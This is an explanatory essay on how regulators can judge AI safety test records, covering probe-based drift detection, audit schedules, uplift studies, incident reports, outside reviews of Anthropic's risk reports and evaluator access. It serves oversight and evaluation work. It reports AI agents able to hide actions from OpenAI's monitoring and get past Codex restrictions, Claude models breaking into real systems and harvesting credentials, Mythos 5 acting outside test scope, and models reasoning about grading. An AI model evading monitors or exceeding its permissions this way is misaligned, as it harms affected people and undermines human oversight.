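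In a test of ProbeID, an agent performed 16 tasks after some of its tools had been secretly replaced with altered versions. The agent received at least one wrong value from a tool in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose changes the probes couldn't expose. One tool worked on data that had to be created first, and the probes referred to data that didn't exist. The other accepted only seven different probes. Both tools passed every check, and sending the same probes more often would not have helped. The agent's measured success rate was 100 percent with and without the wrong values, so the errors could not be detected from that score either.

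The same can happen with the chatbot if its provider changes a filter that applies only to requests in Zulu. A tester who sends a thousand English requests will see no drift, however often they repeat them. A change to the weights is easier to notice, because further training usually alters most of a model's weights and so affects its responses on unrelated subjects too. Even then, the tester may learn only that something has changed, and not that the harm affects Zulu requests.

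Keeping the probes secret makes a change harder to hide, because an attacker who knows a fixed list can make an altered tool respond correctly to everything on it. Chen and colleagues instead draw a secret random sample from a larger collection. If the altered tool still responds correctly to 90 percent of that collection, 32 random probes have a 97 percent chance of detecting the change.

Most drift occurs without an attacker. Chen and colleagues also checked 59 real tools for eleven weeks, and seven gave changed responses even though their version numbers stayed the same. Three were weather tools with legitimate updates, and three others changed because reinstallation brought in a newer version of supporting software. A version number in a provider's record may likewise cover only part of what determines a model's output.

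### Testing by the calendar or after each change

Local Law 144 requires a yearly test. A yearly test is easy to plan and enforce, and it doesn't depend on the provider to report changes. It can also take account of developments outside the model, such as a jailbreak published since the last one. But if a model changes once, on a random day of the year, the record will be out of date for six months on average before the next test.

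Facchini wants changes to the model to trigger new audits instead. Abraham and Bucknall propose a version of this with three triggers. A marked shift in capability or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in responses would require the provider to update its documentation. A change to a component, such as the system prompt or a filter, would require the provider to disclose the change within a fixed time. The proposal's numerical thresholds are so far only illustrations.

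A rule that requires retesting after each change fails if nobody reports the change, and it can also require far too many tests. The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so a provider that adjusted its filters every two weeks would never finish one evaluation before the next was due. For a host like DeepInfra, where nearly every check triggered an alarm, the rule would be unworkable unless it exempted changes below a minimum size.

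The two schedules work better together. A cheap monitor can run every hour. When it raises an alarm, or when the provider announces an update, the tester repeats the fixed probes for dangerous capabilities and safeguards. If those results move by more than the model's normal variation, the tester runs a full evaluation. The tester also sets a deadline for the next full evaluation, in case the monitor and the probes both miss a change.

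Someone independent of the provider has to run at least part of this testing, with probes it hasn't seen. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they examined have terms of service that forbid or could discourage benchmarking, so they propose legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

The tester must also choose what to compare each new run with. Leshin and colleagues start from a new reference run after every alarm, which is practical for finding the next change. But a provider might make ten updates that each lower the refusal rate by one percentage point. A test that can detect only changes of at least 3 points would probably miss all of them if it compared each version with the previous one. Comparing the tenth update with the reference run from the original evaluation would show a fall of 10 points.

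## From a test record to a regulatory decision

Even if the regulator checked and accepted all six premises about the chatbot, it still wouldn't know how much damage the chatbot will do. It would know that fewer than three in 1,000 requests for attack code succeed, whoever sends them and however they word them, and that the chatbot in service is the one the tester examined.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the test record leaves out. If 1,000 of the chatbot's daily requests come from people who intend harm, up to three of those people get attack code each day, or about 1,100 a year. Suppose four in five of them would have found equally good code elsewhere, one in 50 of the rest carries out a successful attack, and an average attack does €200,000 of damage. The chatbot then causes about four extra attacks a year and a little under €900,000 of damage. Suppose instead that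 none of them could have found the code elsewhere, one in five carries out a successful attack, and an average attack does €2 million of damage. The damage is then about €440 million a year, 500 times as much, with the same test record.

A regulator needs fewer of these numbers when a provider claims that its model lacks a capability. If a model can't write attack code, for example, it doesn't matter how many criminals ask for it. If the provider relies on safeguards instead, the regulator needs all of the numbers.

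Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has recommended that safety evaluations measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely, not just what the model can do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a user in crisis.

### Testing the whole product

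Customers use a model together with filters, tools and monitoring, any of which can fail even when the model behaves as it did in the test. In a *system test*, evaluators examine the whole system and look for ways around it.

METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot review inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. They also found a possible way for agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to get past security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. A tester who only scored the model's answers would have missed the first flaw, because it was in the monitoring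 system, not the model.

Filters can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of that document, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automatic filter (a classifier). The company had overlooked the gap and revised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons because of it. Even a perfect record from testing the model alone would not have revealed the gap.

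### What people could do without the model

To find out how much a model helps, researchers can run an uplift study, which works much like a drug trial:

1. They recruit people with about as much skill as the misuser they are worried about.
2. They assign them at random to two groups. One may use the internet, and the other may use the internet and the model.
3. Both groups get the same task, which has to be a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one.
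4. A scorer who doesn't know who was in which group judges the results.

Uplift is the difference in success rate between the group with the model and the group without it. Suppose 12 of 30 people succeed with the model and 6 of 30 without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +43, so the model may have made no difference or may have helped a lot. With 120 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 9 to 31 points. A small study that finds no significant uplift is therefore weak evidence that there is none, just as a short list of passed probes is weak evidence that failures are rare.

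The stand-in task weakens construct validity because growing a harmless microbe may be easier or harder than growing a dangerous one. Volunteers may also give up sooner than a determined attacker would, or do better because the researchers supply a working laboratory. A study that takes months may end after the provider has replaced the model.

Companies have run such trials, but a regulator may see only the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". Amodei gave this as a reason for Anthropic's strict biology filters, which block enough legitimate work that some competitors advertise looser ones. Anthropic's willingness to accept this drawback makes the statement more credible, but the reply gives no figures. A regulator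 would need the number of participants, both groups' success rates, what the comparison group could use, and which version of the model the other group had.

As a first check on the chatbot, the regulator could ask a few programmers to spend an afternoon looking for equivalent attack code with a search engine and freely downloadable models. If they find it easily, the uplift from this chatbot is probably small, at least for people with their skills.

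### Who is asking, and why

The provider has to monitor real use to learn how many people want attack code and what they want it for. In the same reply, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. This is good evidence that such users exist, which no probe set could have established. It can't give an upper limit on their number, because the company only counts the attempts it notices. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic admitted in a filing to US financial regulators that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment.

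A user's aims are also hard to infer from a message, since a student and a thief may type the same request. If a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can monitor the people who run the model on their own computers.

Monitoring also shows how well test scores predict behavior in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how often models respected warnings in tests and in production. To the company's surprise, models that reasoned a lot about how they would be graded did better in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test helped show which models were safer, but it gave the wrong rate for some of them.

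### How bad a failure can be

A failed probe counts as one failure whether the code would crash a browser tab or a hospital's computer systems. Incident reports give much more detail about what happened. In one of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, an early model used a password it had found to gain administrator access. IBTimes UK reports that the model then collected more passwords and similar credentials, changed system settings and accessed a person's personal information.

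Incident reports are less useful for estimating how often incidents happen. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. While collecting material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, and only then discovered the fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about these transcripts, although the reviewer was one of the company's own models. But four in 481 million isn't a meaningful failure rate, because in most of those runs the model probably had no way to reach an outside system.

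Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organisations. This is a high rate, but it applies only to one kind of test with the hacking safeguards off.

There are no incident reports for the worst harms, such as an epidemic that an AI model helped to start, so the regulator has to rely on scenarios and expert judgement.

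### Deciding how much is too much

Even a regulator with perfect figures for all of this would have to decide whether the expected damage is acceptable. That decision depends on values and on the benefits, such as security engineers using the same chatbot to find security holes before criminals do.

A threshold written down in advance makes the decision easier to check, but people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed this threshold at the time. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. There can be good reasons for a change, but a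 regulator should ask for the old wording and the result under it.

Governments can also keep their thresholds secret. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that the US government has an undisclosed framework for evaluating which advanced models companies may release. A freedom-of-information request produced 132 pages of records, but Marcus found that they revealed very little of the framework. Secrecy makes sense for test questions, but much less for the acceptable level of risk, because outsiders who don't know that level can't check whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

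### METR's review of a risk report

An outside evaluator has already tried to judge this kind of evidence as a whole. A main section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight numbered claims that there is little risk from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably prevent much of the harm. The alignment tests support only one of the four parts of the claim about unnoticed misalignment. The other three parts draw on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trained these ones.

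Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

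They had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This helps to explain why they relied on the model's limited capability. If monitoring misses things, there is less reason to believe the company would prevent much of the harm, and alignment tests are poor evidence if they might not detect a misaligned model. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safer even if both monitoring and alignment tests fail.

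METR had reached a similar verdict in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. It based this partly on an internal survey about how staff used its models. METR (2026) criticised the survey's size and questions and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do the work.

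An official who records only "independent evaluator agrees that risk is low" leaves out the most useful part of both reviews, which is the reasoning behind that conclusion. If risk is judged low because the model's capability is limited, that conclusion may be wrong for the next model, even if the provider keeps every safeguard in place.

The October review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal report, so they were judging Anthropic's account of its evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it. It made no cuts, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

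### Three levels of access

How much an evaluator can find out depends on what the company provides. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels in January:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Very little | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
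| AL2, grey-box | Also see some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | A substantial amount | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | See all internal activity and train the model further | Nearly everything relevant | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The information can include training data, internal test results and details of the safeguards. Evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that with more access and time, evaluators would miss fewer dangerous capabilities. They would also overstate fewer, because they could repeat tests that gave surprising results and find mistakes in their own set-up.

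Companies have reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators access, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets, take know-how to a rival or misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks as other industries do, for instance with temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 (black-box access) to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. On that reading, a provider could describe black-box access as appropriate. That seems too generous for a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, because an evaluator who can't train the model further can't rule out that someone else could bring out the capability that way. Black-box access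 is more defensible for checking whether customers can get attack code from the chatbot, because customers have only that access themselves.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge at a meeting with President Trump. According to NPR, they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

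OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further and committed to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because a model can do damage while the company is still developing it and using it internally. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring supports the argument, since the evaluators needed to work inside the company to find it.

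Nobody has settled what makes an embedded evaluator independent. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but receives access and free use of models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if it isn't paid.

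The terms are improving in some cases. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses they publish, as Akinai (2026) reported in Japanese in *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access*. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the arrangement as far from the independence standards for bank examiners, because companies still decide who gets access.

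Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objects that access is not itself evidence and asks how to make sure that evaluation results are useful. Recent cases support this objection. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. In another project, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

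In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that withholding the details makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing them could help others speed up too. That is a reasonable argument against publication, but a poor one for withholding the details from a regulator bound to secrecy. Such a regulator can treat evaluators' access as evidence when the evaluators report what they checked, what they found and what the company wouldn't let them see, and when officials can read the unredacted report.

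California's law depends on officials who can do this. In the Carnegie Endowment's November report on putting the law into practice, Ziosi and colleagues argue that the state has to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also has to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks must be and which incident reports to handle first. An official could then compare the chatbot provider's claim of no failures with an outside test and with reports of real attacks.

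Finding enough qualified people may be the harder problem. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the state office that receives companies' reports, another has joined Anthropic and a third has joined OpenAI. If regulators, companies and evaluators all recruit from the same small group, rules about conflicts of interest become more important and harder to follow.

### How much legal weight a record should have

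One position is that a probe-set record should be a minimum condition for entering the market. Every provider would run the same list of probes, and a model that failed badly would be barred. This requirement would be cheap, treat companies alike and catch gross failures. But providers might train their models to pass the list, and officials might start to treat a pass as sufficient for approval.

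In a second position, the record is one part of a structured safety argument, as in Anthropic's risk report. OpenAI similarly combines fixed tests with attacks by AI agents and monitoring of real use, and considers the combination stronger evidence than any one of the three. The argument can include what the probes miss. But it may be very long, the provider writes it, and several parts may depend on the same assumption, such as that the model does not recognise tests. If it does, alignment tests and capability tests can both mislead. The METR reviews show that a skilled reader can find such weaknesses, but a regulator without such readers may just be impressed by the argument's length.

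NPR quotes Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, as saying that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI well, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make sure that results mean much outside the tested settings. These are good reasons not to approve a model because it passed. They are much weaker reasons to conclude, as sceptics might, that a failure should have no legal weight, because one valid success at a dangerous task proves that the model can do it.

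The law should therefore give failures more weight than passes. A serious failure on the finished product could stop a release until the provider has dealt with it, while a provider with a clean record would still have to make the rest of its argument for release. This would give providers a reason to look less hard for failures, but a regulator can reduce that incentive by using its own secret probes, requiring a minimum testing effort, and not punishing providers for failures they found, reported and fixed before release.

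### Matching the evidence to the decision

Regulators also have more choices than permitting or forbidding a release, and some need much less evidence than others:

| Decision | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|
| Ask the provider for an explanation | One failed probe, one incident, an unexplained change in behaviour, or a record without the test settings |
| Order more tests or an outside evaluator | A claim about severe harm that depends on probes the provider picked, or a ceiling that allows too many failures |
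| Limit release to selected users | A valid success at a dangerous task, and no convincing adaptive test of the safeguards |
| Permit general release of a model with dangerous capabilities | Adaptive tests of the whole product, an estimate of uplift, working monitoring, and an outside review of the private evidence, all judged against a threshold set in advance |
| Forbid or withdraw a release | A capability for severe harm, and a way round the safeguards that the provider can't close |

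A weak signal is enough to justify a regulator's question to a provider, because answering an unnecessary one takes only a few days' work. A decision to permit or forbid a release needs stronger evidence, because a mistake can get people killed or deprive millions of a useful product. Permission to publish a model's weights needs the strongest evidence, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

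Limited release is often the best choice while evidence is still coming in. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, a limited set of partners used them for cyberdefence. Such intermediate steps are attractive because, as Ziosi and colleagues describe, governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

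When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Weak evidence keeps a chatbot off the market if the provider must prove it safe, but not if the regulator must prove it dangerous. Requiring the provider to prove safety is easier to defend for harms that could kill thousands of people, because the disaster could happen before the regulator has proof. When the harm is code that crashes a browser, the same requirement would block a lot of useful software for little benefit.

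Someone has to check that the provider does what the regulator orders. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 179 outside findings of significant risk in advanced models. For 154 of them (86 percent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so the true share without such a response is probably lower. But outsiders can't easily verify a quiet fix, and even METR and Redwood Research hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring when they published their summary. A regulator that orders a provider to fix the chatbot should have someone other than the provider repeat the attack that worked, and try new variants of it, before accepting that the problem is gone.
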